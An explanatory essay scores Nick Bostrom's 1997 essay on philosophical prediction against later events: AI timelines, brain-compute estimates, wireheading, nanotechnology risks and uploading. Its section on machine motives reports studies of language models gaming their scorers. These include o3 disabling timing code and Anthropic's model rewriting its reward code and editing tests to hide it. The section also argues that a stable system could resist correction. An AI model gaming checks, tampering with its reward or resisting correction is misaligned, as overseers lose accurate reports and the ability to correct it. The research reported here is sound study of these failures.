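# Bostrom's 1997 essay "Predictions from Philosophy?" checked against later events

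## What the essay proposed and how its claims can be scored

Nick Bostrom is a Swedish-born philosopher best known for *Superintelligence* (2014), a book on the dangers of machines that are smarter than people. Bostrom's *Curriculum Vitae* lists early studies in philosophy, physics, mathematical logic and artificial intelligence. In April 1997, when he was 24 and early in a doctorate at the London School of Economics, he put an essay online called "Predictions from Philosophy?", subtitled "How philosophers could make themselves useful". It proposed a kind of philosophy that aims to make predictions, and applied it to machine superintelligence, molecular machinery, copying minds into computers and the apparent emptiness of the universe. Nearly thirty years later, a few of its claims can be checked against events, but it is still too early to check most of them.

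### The case for a polymath

Bostrom (1997), in *Predictions from Philosophy?*, described an unfilled role for a "polymath", someone who surveys the whole of science and works out what it means for society's long-term goals. He argued that some problems need several sciences at once, and that a few of these threaten the survival of intelligent life. In his view, specialists find such problems too difficult and leave them to politicians and the press, or to nobody. Collecting expert reports does not help much, because a policymaker who lacks the basics of each discipline cannot tell which report matters. Bostrom agreed that nobody can master all of modern science, but he proposed that the polymath work out the implications of advances in fields such as physics and leave the advances themselves to specialists.

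Bostrom gave three reasons for philosophers to work on prediction. They have long been free to study whatever interests them, and a popular view in the profession is that one science after another developed under the protection of that freedom. Their training in analysis and in clarifying concepts is a good base for learning the science. And some classical philosophical problems turn out to have consequences for what will actually happen. The appeal to history is weak, since philosophy could have helped physics develop and still be poor at forecasting. The essay also gives no evidence that conceptual training improves anyone's predictions. It does argue for the claim about classical problems, using specific cases.

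One case is the Doomsday argument, which the astrophysicist Brandon Carter conceived and the philosopher John Leslie developed. It can be illustrated with two urns, one holding ten numbered balls and the other a million. If the left-hand urn is equally likely to be either one, and ball number 7 is drawn from it, the probability that it is the small urn becomes (1/10) ÷ (1/10 + 1/1,000,000), or 0.99999. The argument applies the same reasoning to people numbered in order of birth. Anyone alive in 1997 was roughly the sixty-billionth human, a rank far more likely if 100 billion people ever live than if many trillions do, so an early end for humanity becomes more probable than it looked. Bostrom had once thought the argument flawed, but by 1997 he was "not so certain anymore". In 2003, *Nick Bostrom's home page* called it inconclusive, "although not for any trivial reason". This leaves no prediction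 to score, but the case shows how a puzzle in probability theory could bear on human survival.

Another example is uploading, or whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain's structure in enough detail to run a working simulation of that mind on a computer. Whether a person would survive a scan that destroyed the brain is an old question about personal identity. Bostrom reasoned that if hard thinking can settle the question, educated opinion will tend towards the answer. People who expect the scan to kill them will be reluctant to undergo it, so the answer helps predict whether a society will upload itself. The prediction depends on philosophers coming to agree, which the essay assumes ("let us assume") without arguing for it.

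By superintelligence Bostrom meant a system that drastically outperforms the best present-day humans in every way, including science, wisdom and social skills, so a machine that beats everyone only at mathematics would not qualify. Strong nanotechnology means machines that can place atoms in almost any arrangement physical law permits, including copies of themselves. A von Neumann probe is a spacecraft that lands and builds copies of itself from the material it finds, which then fly on to other stars. The Fermi paradox is the puzzle that we see no sign of extraterrestrial civilisations although there are very many planets. Such probes make it harder to explain, because a single launch by any civilisation could start a wave of colonisation.

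### Versions and dates

The text on Bostrom's site is dated 9 April 1997, with modifications on 21 October 1997 and 19 September 1998. A forecast for "within 40 years" therefore falls due in 2037 if counted from the first version, or 2038 if counted from the last. The closing section, on transhumanism (a movement in favour of using technology to change the human condition), was at least partly written after April 1997, because it mentions a conference from that summer and cites work dated 1998. It also contains the essay's longest forecast, for 70 years.

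Bostrom first posted drafts of other parts of the essay to a transhumanist mailing list. *Superintelligences' motivation* (Bostrom, 1997), posted on 28 January, contains the passage on what a superintelligence would want, and *Attractors and Values* (Bostrom, 1997), posted four days later, contains the passage on where civilisations tend. He made small changes for the essay. In January he wrote that two factors "will be" the most relevant ones for predicting the long-term future, but in the essay he wrote that they "might well be". The economist Robin Hanson (1997), replying in *Superintelligences' motivation*, suggested that a system with full control over itself could want its goals to stay the same. In *Re: Superintelligences' motivation* (1997), Bostrom conceded that "external" was a misleading label for a value of that kind, and he changed it to "internal" in the essay.

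None of these drafts contains a dated forecast, so they cannot show whether the 40-year figure changed between versions. No copy of the April text has been found either. In October 1997, *Foundations of Transhumanism* (Bostrom, 1997) still listed a different site, HedWeb, as his home page. The closest available check is a companion paper, Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1997), in its version of 10 December 1997. There he argued that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of the 21st century, and he put very little trust in Moore's law (the doubling of processor speed every eighteen months or so) beyond about fifteen years. Both points recur in the September 1998 version of the essay, so there is no sign that he changed his mind during those nine months, at least.

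### The claims and the rules for marking them

The essay mixes Bostrom's forecasts with other people's, and a quick reader can easily credit him with both.

| Subject | Wording or substance | Type | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | "more than 50% chance" of its creation "within 40 years, possibly much sooner" | Own forecast | 2037–2038 |
| Moore's law | Extrapolations "beyond 15 years are very uncertain" | Own forecast, about the limits of forecasting | 2012–2013 |
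| Brain science | Neuroscience can "hopefully" supply the principles for human-level AI "within the next two decades" | Own forecast, hedged | 2017–2018 |
| Strong nanotechnology | Could arrive "relatively soon (perhaps even within a few decades)" | Own forecast, hedged | No fixed date |
| Past life on Mars | An answer will "probably have to wait for new space missions" | Own forecast | No fixed date |
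| Early superintelligence | "Some think" it might well come in the first third of the century | Reported view | About 2033 |
| Cog, an American robot | Would mimic the non-linguistic behaviour of a two-year-old "in a couple of years" | Reported hope | About 2000 |
| CAM-Brain, a Japanese project | An artificial brain of a billion neurons | Reported aim | 2001 |
| Computer hardware | Enough for human-level AI "within a few decades" | Reported argument | No fixed date |
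| The "Technology Postulate" | Several of six radical technologies feasible within 70 years, if civilisation continues | Conditional; a shared transhumanist premise | 2067–2068 |
| AI and nanotechnology | Superhuman AI would quickly lead to strong nanotechnology, and the reverse | Conditional | None |
| Independent life on Mars | Would make at least one of four assumptions about life and civilisations almost certainly false | Conditional | None |
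| Machine motives | A system with full knowledge of and power over itself cannot run on pleasure and pain | Theoretical claim | None |
| Advanced civilisations | May all come to decide alike | Hypothesis, "kept in mind as a possibility" | None |
| Control of superintelligence | Could its makers program it to be good? Could it outwit them? | Open questions | None |

The distinction between the views Bostrom reported and the forecasts he made is less clear than it appears in the table. "Some think" reads as a report of other people's views, but Bostrom was one of those people, since he argued in the companion paper for superintelligence in the first third of the century. His looser forecast, better than even odds within 40 years, is still the one to score because he attached a probability to it in his own name.

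Questions are not counted as correct predictions, because they rule nothing out and so can't turn out wrong. Bostrom asked more than twenty about superintelligence, including whether a superintelligence could manipulate people into promoting its aims despite strict precautions. That question looks farsighted in 2026, and he may deserve praise for his choice of subject.

An open forecast, one whose date has not arrived, is not scored as right or wrong, though events can make it look more or less likely than it did in 1997. A conditional claim can be tested only once its condition holds; until then, only the argument for it can be judged. Reported views count for or against the people who held them, though Bostrom's choice of which to report is some evidence of his own judgement.

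This report scores the essay's conclusions and reasons separately. If superintelligence arrived in 2035 by a route quite unlike the one the essay found most promising, the date would be right but much of the argument for it would be wrong. A prediction can also fail through bad luck even though the argument for it was sound.

The Brier score, a standard measure for probability forecasts, is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. One who says 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not, which is still a small difference. Someone who had said 5% in 1997 would score 0.90 if the event happened and 0.0025 if it did not. Bostrom therefore risked little by saying "more than 50%", and his estimate is interesting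 mainly when compared with those of people who thought the whole idea absurd.

### Whether such forecasts are worth marking

Two reviews from 2022 reached opposite conclusions about the record of such long-range forecasts, which a sceptic could dismiss as too vague or too unreliable to bother with. One was *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In it he quotes and answers a challenge from the economist Tyler Cowen, who asked how good past thinkers were at predicting the future, if one does not pick only those who became famous for getting big things right. Karnofsky judged mid-twentieth-century science-fiction writers on their nonfiction predictions and found them neither great nor terrible.

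Dan Luu, an engineer and blogger, disagreed that September. Linch (2022), in *[Linkpost] Dan Luu*, summarised his argument that the record of futurists is "overall quite bad" and that this counts against present-day attempts at long-range prediction as well. Working from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, Luu scored Ray Kurzweil at 7% accuracy, Michio Kaku at 3% and Patrick Dixon at 10%, and found most of Alvin Toffler's predictions too vague to grade.

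How to score forecasts is as disputed as the forecasts themselves. An often-repeated tally of 147 predictions by Kurzweil counts 127 (86%) as correct or essentially correct, but Luu checked the list cited in support of that figure and got 7%. *dan luu on futurist predictions*, a reply to Luu, likewise describes him as evaluating track records "pretty differently". Because scorers can differ this much, a percentage for Bostrom would mean almost nothing without the wording of each claim and the standard used to score it.

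Luu's explanation of why forecasters fail counts more strongly against the essay. The worst forecasters applied a few big ideas to every subject while knowing little about each, whereas the better ones knew a domain deeply and tended to learn from their mistakes. A polymath surveying all of science is very vulnerable to the first fault. Bostrom did ask for full-time study and a "sound comprehension of the basic principles" of every field involved, which is the right safeguard in principle, if anyone can manage it.

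Cowen's warning about selection applies too. People look up this essay because Bostrom later became famous for his work on superintelligence, one of its subjects, and few people look up the web pages of philosophers who backed the wrong technology in 1997. It therefore seems fair to give the essay somewhat less credit for choosing superintelligence.

Bostrom later conceded half of the sceptic's point. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009) he called predictions about technology and society "notoriously unreliable", but he also called the idea of giving them up altogether "misguided". The 1997 essay already contains the better argument for continuing to make predictions, which is that people will base important decisions on guesses about the future whether they admit it or not, so the guesses may as well be open to criticism. This seems right, and it is enough to justify scoring old predictions,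 even if they score badly.

### What became of the proposal

The essay itself soon fell into obscurity. *Colloquia Manilana* printed it in 2000. By 2003 Bostrom had listed it under "Miscellaneous & Old Hat", and his site now lists it under "Some additional old, moldy items".

The programme the essay proposed did better. In 2005 Bostrom became founding director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which ran until April 2024. Bostrom lists among its technical reports a roadmap for whole brain emulation (2008), a survey on machine intelligence (2011) and a model of competition between AI developers (2013). The institute also worked on biological risks, and during the Covid pandemic it published a study of how well government interventions worked. In a closing notice, it blamed its closure on administrative trouble with its host, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which had frozen its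 hiring and fundraising in 2020. Bostrom founded the Macrostrategy Research Initiative in 2024 and is now its principal researcher.

Much of this work maps risks and options but gives few dates. *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, says he "rarely makes concrete predictions". That is a marked shift for someone who had called for a philosophy whose aim is prediction. The 1997 essay is unusually easy to check because it gives percentages and deadlines.

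The essay also recommended "Idea Futures", Hanson's plan for a market in bets on disputed scientific and technological claims, whose prices would give policymakers a consensus probability. *Transhuman Page*, an old directory of links, lists an early market of this kind, the Foresight Exchange. Real-money exchanges such as Kalshi and Polymarket now run such markets, though people bet far more money there on elections and sport than on disputed science.

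## Superintelligence: the date, the route and the motives

### The date

Bostrom did not explain how he reached his estimate of better than even odds of superintelligence within 40 years. The companion paper, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998), comes closest to an explanation. It combines estimates of the brain's computing power, the trend in computer speed and a guess about neuroscience into a case for expecting superhuman AI in the first third of the 21st century.

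*When Machines Outsmart Humans* (Bostrom 2000), printed in the journal *Futures* in 2003, was his next statement and a more cautious one. It said that human-level machine intelligence "might well appear within the next half century". This prediction sets an easier target than his earlier one, allows ten more years to reach it and gives no probability. He still expected superintelligence to follow quickly, since computers that doubled in speed every two years would think over a hundred times faster than people within fourteen years of matching them.

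In March 2008 Bostrom added a postscript to the companion paper, saying he had outlined "the case for" an early date without denying that there was also a case against. All things considered, he gave superintelligence by 2033 less than a 50% chance. This is consistent with the 1997 essay, since someone could hold both views by giving it, for example, a 47% chance by 2033 and 52% by 2038. But if Bostrom's view did not change between the two statements, his even-odds date must fall within that window of about five years.

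His statements from 2014 make that harder. For *Superintelligence*, he and the philosopher Vincent Müller had asked four groups of experts when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that 170 of the 549 people polled replied. Many of the 549 had attended conferences that one or both men organised. The median estimates were a 10% chance of such machines by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075, and a 75% chance that machines greatly surpassing every human in most professions would follow within 30 years. Among the 29 who replied from a list of the hundred most-cited AI authors, the median date for a 50% chance of the first kind of machine was 2050, and the median chance that the second would follow within 30 years was 50%.

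Bostrom thought the experts were too confident that human-level machines would arrive this century. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* (2014) quotes his comment that their median estimates "do not have enough probability mass on later arrival dates". That comment is about late dates and doesn't show when he thought the odds would reach 50%. *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (Bostrom, 2014) is better evidence of his own view. In it he denied having "any strong opinion" on timing and said that 50% for human-level machines by 2050 "doesn't seem entirely crazy". If he still gave superintelligence better than even odds by 2038, he should have found that figure too low. He had probably moved to later dates by then, or at least become less sure.

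Since then he has moved back. In *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*, Al-Sibai (2025) reported him as saying "It's all happening now" and that the world seemed "on the track towards" artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as humans. On his home page in 2026, Bostrom called the birth of superintelligence "presumably not very far off". In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) treated the launch date as a practical decision. Under many of the assumptions he tried, the best policy was to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. He did not give a year in any of these remarks.

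Superintelligence, as the essay defines it, had not arrived by December 2026, because a system that lags in even one ability does not qualify. AI systems play chess and Go better than any person and have solved mathematical problems that the best mathematicians could not. They are still less dependable than a good professional on long jobs with loose instructions, especially when the job includes deciding which results matter. Bostrom himself uses AI models for work that suits a capable assistant. In Raskin's *Interview with Nick Bostrom*, he describes using them as a "preliminary critic" of his ideas, and to find literature and proofread. He expects machines to surpass all human skills, but he speaks of this as a future event.

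Other people's forecasts used to be much later than his. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* describes a poll of 193 fellows of the main American AI association, which used the definition of superintelligence from Bostrom's book. Of these, 67% expected superintelligence, but more than 25 years away, after 2041. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that in a 2022 tournament, people with strong forecasting records gave only a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030. Their even-odds date for advanced AI was 2060. In late 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose even-odds date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in its survey the year before.

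With ten to twelve years left, "more than 50%" looks like a reasonable estimate, though few experts would have agreed in 1997 or even in 2016. The strict standard set by the word "every" is now the main reason the prediction might fail.

### The route

The most checkable part of the argument is the companion paper's calculation of when computers would match the brain. Bostrom multiplied about 10^11 neurons by 5×10^3 synapses per neuron, 10^2 signals per second and 5 bits per signal, and rounded the result, 2.5×10^17, to 10^17 operations per second. His low estimate, 10^14, came from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who worked out how much computing a robot needs to detect edges as the retina does and scaled it up to the whole brain.

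The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5×10^12 operations a second. Reaching the low estimate of 10^14 from there required log₂(10^14 ÷ 1.5×10^12) ≈ 6.1 doublings, and reaching the high estimate of 10^17 required log₂(10^17 ÷ 1.5×10^12) ≈ 16.0.

| Brain estimate (operations a second) | Doublings | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 18 months | Bostrom's printed years | First supercomputer to pass it |
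|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 6.1 | start of 2004 | early 2007 | 2004–2008 | Blue Gene/L, 2005 |
| 10^17 | 16.0 | end of 2013 | end of 2021 | 2015–2024 | Summit, 2018 |

The printed years are up to two years later than the calculations give, for no stated reason, but both ranges turned out right. The prediction in the *Futures* article that supercomputers would reach the high estimate before 2019 was also right. Japan's Fugaku passed even the unrounded figure of 2.5×10^17 in 2020. The top speed doubled about every fifteen months between 1997 and 2018, so the trend lasted well beyond 2012, the year after which Bostrom did not trust it to continue.

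Bostrom did not predict that machines would become intelligent as soon as the hardware existed, and they did not. He allowed up to ten more years for AI researchers to get access to such hardware, and he treated software as a separate problem. In postscripts from 2005 and 2008, he reported no major breakthrough in general AI. His explanation of the field's earlier failures has held up well, though. He blamed the stagnation of the 1970s and 1980s on computers with roughly the power of an insect's brain, and neural networks improved enormously once researchers had the computing power to run large ones.

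On software, Bostrom wrote that perhaps the most interesting approach was massively parallel computing in the form of neural networks built into hardware. Classical AI at the time relied on hand-written rules. Neural networks were a good bet, but not an obvious one even fifteen years later. When Müller and Bostrom asked their experts which research might contribute most to human-level machines, 40% chose artificial neural networks, which came fourth, and 48% chose cognitive science. Bostrom was wrong about the form, since most of today's networks are software running on general-purpose parallel chips rather than dedicated circuits.

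He was also wrong about how to train neural networks. Backpropagation measures the error in a network's output, works backwards through the layers to find how much each connection contributed, and adjusts the connections to reduce the error. Bostrom thought it suited networks of up to a few thousand neurons but "doesn't scale well". He also objected that it needs a correct answer for every output, which is seldom available. He had more hope for Hebbian learning, a biologically realistic method that strengthens connections between neurons that fire together.

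Backpropagation now trains large language models, some of which have hundreds of billions of adjustable connections. Training models to predict the next word of a text overcame the second objection, because the text itself supplies the correct answer and there is a great deal of text. Dismissing backpropagation is the worst technical misjudgement in either paper.

The forecast for neuroscience also failed. In the companion paper, Bostrom made a "wild guess" that by about 2012 researchers would understand the brain's basic principles well enough to implement them on a computer. In 2014, he wrote that a full understanding of the brain was "a very long way off" and that a few basic principles might still be undiscovered. Engineers built today's leading AI systems without waiting for those principles. Brain research contributed to the original idea of neural networks, but it did not provide the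 design of these systems.

One of Bostrom's arguments from neuroscience has held up much better. He cited an experiment in which researchers rerouted visual input to the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, and the region became sensitive to visual features. He concluded that the cortex has little built-in knowledge of particular subjects, so a fairly uniform network with a good learning rule might pick up most abilities from its input. Language models fit that description, although most of their input was text, and he had expected it to come from cameras, microphones and robot limbs.

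By 2014 Bostrom had a broader list of routes to superintelligence. One was brute force, in which large amounts of hardware would partly replace mathematical insight. He considered this undesirable because it could succeed without anyone fully understanding the result. He had genetic algorithms in mind, but his description fits modern AI better than anything in the 1997 papers does. He also took nanotechnology and simulated brains seriously as routes, but neither plays a part in current systems.

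The projects the essay named did badly. Cog, a humanoid robot that Rodney Brooks's group built at MIT, learned to reach for things and follow faces, but the group had stopped work on it by 2003 and it never behaved like a two-year-old. Hugo de Garis, who led CAM-Brain, did not have a billion-neuron brain in 2001, and the national Japanese project he wanted to launch next never happened. These were other people's hopes, but Bostrom took them as signs that "the pursuit is closing in", a judgment that was at least a decade too early.

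### The motives

Bostrom attached no date to his argument about what a superintelligence would want, but experiments on language models have begun to provide relevant evidence. The argument concerns an autopotent system, one with full knowledge of itself and full power to change itself, perhaps using a robot arm that can rewire its circuits. Bostrom thought superintelligences would tend to be autopotent, either because people allowed it or because the machines were cunning enough to arrange it.

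Suppose the makers of a superintelligence want it to solve a hard physics problem and offer it pleasure as a reward. If pleasure is its ultimate goal, it has no reason to work on the physics, because it can switch on the pleasure directly, at full strength and for as long as it likes. It can even put itself into exactly the state it would have reached by solving the problem. Researchers now call this direct triggering of reward wireheading, after the electrical stimulation of reward centres in the brain.

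Bostrom's remedy was to make solving the problem the system's ultimate goal. Neither feeling pleasure nor falsely believing the problem is solved would achieve that goal, so the system would not rewire itself. He also thought the makers could keep pleasure in the scheme if they added a value of stability: "don't rewire your own motivation centre!"

Bostrom's argument that pleasure and pain could not motivate an autopotent system works if the system's final goal is to experience reward. But Bostrom does not consider that rewarding a system may not give it that goal. In machine learning, a training program uses reward as a signal to adjust the system, which may end up pursuing physics, approval, or anything else that tended to accompany reward during training.

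Bostrom also seems wrong to call the pleasure-driven system "unstable". A machine in permanent bliss has no reason to change itself, so it is stable but useless. It may also be harmful. Bostrom assumed, in brackets, that the system would be convinced its supervisors would not interfere. If it is not convinced, it has a reason to stop them.

By 2014 Bostrom took this danger much more seriously. Grace's *Superintelligence 12* (2014), which summarizes a chapter of his book, lists wireheading among the failures that could end in human extinction. Grace also explains that a modest goal may have no natural stopping point, because an agent that wants only ten paperclips can always use more resources to become surer that it has made ten. An agent that wants its reward switched on, and kept on, could likewise keep using resources to make that reward more secure.

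The bigger gap in the 1997 remedy is that it does not explain how to give a machine an external goal. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) considered a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness and so needs a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes by how good they are. Nobody knows how to write that formula. Developers instead reward something they can measure, such as a grader's approval of an answer to the physics problem. A system that learns to seek the grader's approval has an external goal, as Bostrom recommended, but its goal is not to solve the physics problem.

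The Next Web (2021) describes a cleaning robot that is rewarded for the amount of cleaning fluid it uses, so it pours the fluid down the sink. This is reward hacking but not wireheading, although the article treats the two terms as names for the same glitch. The robot has not touched its reward mechanism and really has used the fluid, but its makers picked a bad measure. A wireheading robot would set its reward counter to the maximum and leave the fluid in the bottle. Bostrom's remedy prevents wireheading, but it does not stop a robot from exploiting a bad measure.

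Language models sometimes game the measure used to score them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, gave several models programming and AI-research tasks with automatic scoring, and published the results in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). OpenAI's o3 gamed the score in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) on a set of tasks where it could generally read the scoring code, and in 8 of 1,087 (0.7%) on a larger and more varied set. In one task that rewarded fast code, it found the answer the scoring program had already worked out, returned that as its own and disabled part of the timing. When METR asked o3 ten times whether the user intended this sort of behaviour, it answered no each time.

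An experiment at Anthropic came closer to wireheading. Denison and colleagues, in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game, beginning with flattery, and then let it edit the code that calculated its own reward. The model rewrote the code to raise its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of those it also altered the tests that could have exposed the change. A model without this training never rewrote its reward code in 100,000 trials. The tampering was rare, and the researchers had made it unusually easy, but the model went from gaming tasks to changing the reward itself without any training on that last step.

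Neither experiment involved anything close to an autopotent system, so Bostrom's claim about such systems remains untested. In the Raskin interview he called the current difficulties with alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend) "an unfortunate vindication" of his work on risk. That description fits his 2014 book better than the 1997 essay, which correctly identified one failure but proposed a remedy that does not address the more common one.

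Theorists also doubt that an external goal rules out wireheading entirely. Yampolskiy surveyed the proposals in 2013 in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* and concluded that the problem was unsolved for self-improving systems above a certain level of ability, though many people expected such machines to choose not to wirehead. In *Superintelligence and wireheading*, Stuart Armstrong suggested that wireheading could occur if parts of a system became far more capable while the system as a whole did not. For example, a component that monitors the outside world might learn to send only good news.

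Bostrom's stability value looks different in light of his later work. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The 1997 essay leaned this way when it warned against assuming that human psychology carries over to superintelligences, although it also considered whether they might all come to the same decisions. In 2012 he added that some sub-goals are useful for almost any final goal. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, lists several, including self-preservation, acquiring resources and "goal-content integrity", which means keeping one's goals as they are. An agent can foresee that if its goals change, it will stop working towards what it wants now, so it has a reason to prevent the change.

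If that is right, nobody needs to add stability as a separate value, because a capable agent would protect its goals anyway. John Danaher (2014), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1*, notes that Bostrom relies on stable, overwhelming final goals when he answers critics of the orthogonality thesis. In 1997 Bostrom had offered stability as part of the solution. But if training has produced the wrong goal, such as seeking a grader's approval, stability would give the system a reason to resist correction.

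## Nanotechnology and uploading

Most of the radical technologies in the 1997 essay depend on strong nanotechnology. Bostrom wrote that if it proved feasible, "almost everything will be possible", including superhuman AI, uploading, very cheap goods and perhaps the revival of people frozen after death. Early studies suggested that it broke no known physical law, and he thought the only remaining problem was how to build the first machines without similar machines to build them with. He thought strong nanotechnology might arrive "perhaps even within a few decades".

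### The evidence for nanotechnology

Bostrom cited two signs of progress in nanotechnology, but neither was good evidence of it. In 1989 Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer at IBM spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms, dragging them across very cold nickel with the tip of a microscope. The atoms slid easily because xenon hardly bonds to anything. A machine part needs strong bonds in chosen places, and the experiment made none. The other sign was the atom laser that Wolfgang Ketterle's group at MIT had just built, which produced a beam of sodium atoms moving in step like the light waves in a laser. This was important physics, but an atom laser does not put a particular atom in a particular place, and it did not lead to the new way of making chips that Bostrom thought possible.

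Eric Drexler, the engineer whose books Bostrom relied on, proposed "assemblers" that would build objects by holding reactive molecules in exactly the right position. Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry, argued in 2001 that such machines could not work, and the two debated this in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003. Smalley said that controlling a reaction means controlling every atom near it, which would take more mechanical fingers than there is room for, and that atoms would stick to the fingers. Drexler replied that his design had no such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes, which make proteins in cells, already position molecules without them. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water and make only the sorts of material found in living things.

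Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, since Smalley was attacking a machine that Drexler had not proposed. But he had no experiment to show that a machine working outside water could carry out a wide range of reactions. In its 2006 review of the government's nanotechnology programme, the US National Research Council similarly accepted that theorists could calculate how such manufacturing might perform, but concluded that nobody could reliably predict which reactions it could carry out, how fast, or with how many errors. Bostrom's "only problem" was therefore at least two problems, because a machine can obey the laws of physics and still be too slow or unreliable to be useful.

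By December 2026 nobody had built an assembler. In *What Is Transhumanism?* (1998), Bostrom described two possible routes to one, designing new proteins to serve as tools and placing atoms one at a time with a microscope tip. Researchers have made progress on both. Zyvex Labs, an American company, sells equipment that removes chosen hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface. In 2025 a team at CBN Nano Technologies in Canada repeatedly used molecules fixed to silicon to pull single hydrogen atoms off a microscope tip. This is the kind of controlled chemistry Drexler had in mind, but it is still very far from a machine that copies itself.

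Protein design has advanced faster. Researchers can now design proteins that do not exist in nature, and David Baker received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. Most of these proteins still work in water, so they do little to answer Smalley's objection.

Bostrom's later statements on timing were no more precise. In 1998 he said that nanotechnology would certainly not arrive in the next couple of years but might in the first few decades of the 21st century. In a 2005 postscript to his paper on superintelligence, he wrote that nanotechnology had "begun to pick up steam" and was attracting more money and attention. Money was flowing into work called nanotechnology, but most of it paid for new materials, coatings and electronics rather than assemblers. "Perhaps even within a few decades" is too hedged to count as wrong yet, but it looks much too optimistic.

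### Grey goo and weapons

The essay described two dangers. In the grey goo scenario, self-replicating machines escape by accident and convert living things into copies of themselves or some other substance. Bostrom explained that the living world holds energy that the right catalyst could release, and the machines would use it to replicate. He thought the military danger, from terrorists, deranged individuals and Cold War-style standoffs, was "even more threatening".

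That ordering has held up. Drexler, who had made "grey goo" famous in 1986, argued with Chris Phoenix in 2004 that molecular manufacturing does not need free-roaming replicators. A desktop factory could make its products, and even parts for another factory, without being able to survive outside. Drexler said he wished he had never used the term, but he still worried about people building dangerous machines on purpose.

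Bostrom (2002) had already reached much the same conclusion in *Existential Risks*. He ranked the ways intelligent life might suddenly go extinct, roughly by probability, and put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, above nuclear war. Badly programmed superintelligence came fourth and grey goo sixth. He argued that engineers could prevent accidents by avoiding self-replication or by making the machines depend on a chemical that does not occur in the wild. Malice was harder to guard against because a destructive replicator seemed much easier to build than a worldwide defence against one. Two rival states with the technology would also have strong reasons to arm quickly and strike first.

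Bostrom concluded that if a leading laboratory built an assembler before anyone had a defence, and some countries refused to accept controls, other countries might have to use force against those that refused, as a last resort. This drastic policy depended on a guess about which technology was coming.

Others shared the worry. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported an informal poll that asked participants at a conference in Oxford how likely various disasters were before 2100.

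| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Worst nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

The figures are medians, and the median for extinction from any cause was 19%. Sandberg and Bostrom advised taking the results "with a grain of salt", partly because they had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. People who attend a conference on catastrophes are also not a neutral sample. Still, this group thought nanotechnology weapons were as likely as AI to end the human race, which few people who study these risks would say now. In 2020 Toby Ord, a colleague of Bostrom's, estimated a one in ten chance that unaligned AI would cause an existential catastrophe within a century, and he gave no separate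 figure for nanotechnology.

Bostrom moved the same way, though more slowly. *Existential Risk*, his 2013 paper, still named molecular nanotechnology alongside biotechnology and machine intelligence as a source of significant risk. In *Superintelligence*, published a year later, nanotechnology appears mostly as something a superintelligence might invent and use.

### Which comes first

The essay claimed that superintelligence would quickly lead to strong nanotechnology, because it "could tell us how to go about it". It also claimed the reverse, because people could use strong nanotechnology to build much faster copies of the best human brains. AI is clearly arriving before strong nanotechnology, so only the first claim is likely to be tested.

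AI has already helped with one of the two routes to an assembler. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and researchers such as Baker use AI to design new proteins. This gives some support to Bostrom's reasoning, but his claim is conditional on superintelligence, which present systems have not reached. Even a superintelligence might not succeed "quickly", because it might know which experiments to run and still have to wait for the results.

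The reverse claim, that nanotechnology would lead to uploading, was weaker from the start. Even with a machine that could place any atom anywhere, people trying to copy a brain would have to know where everything goes and which details matter. Bostrom admitted in a footnote that the argument was "very oversimplified", but the problem he mentioned was that a mind running a million times faster would find the outside world unbearably slow.

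By 2002 Bostrom advised developing superintelligence before nanotechnology, because superintelligence would speed up work on defences and so shorten the dangerous period between the first destructive replicators and adequate protection. He thought nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer, except possibly by making uploading much easier, which some people might prefer as a route to superintelligence.

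### What uploading needs

Katja Grace's *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (2014) summarises three steps for uploading from Bostrom's book: scanning a brain in enough detail, turning the scans into a working model, and running the model on a powerful enough computer. In an article from the same year, Bostrom described how this might be done. Technicians would freeze or vitrify a brain, cut it into thin slices and photograph them under an array of microscopes. Software would trace the connections between neurons, and researchers would add a model of how each type of neuron behaves.

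None of this requires an assembler, though in 1998 Bostrom thought uploading would "probably require mature nanotechnology". That view had begun to change by 2008, when he and Sandberg published a roadmap for whole brain emulation. They treated emulation as a very large engineering project that might succeed by extending existing methods.

Scanning has made the most visible progress.

| Animal | Neurons in the brain or nervous system | Wiring mapped so far |
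|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | All of it, in 1986 |
| Fruit fly (adult) | About 139,000 | A whole brain, in 2024 |
| Mouse | About 70 million | A cubic millimetre of visual cortex, in 2025 |
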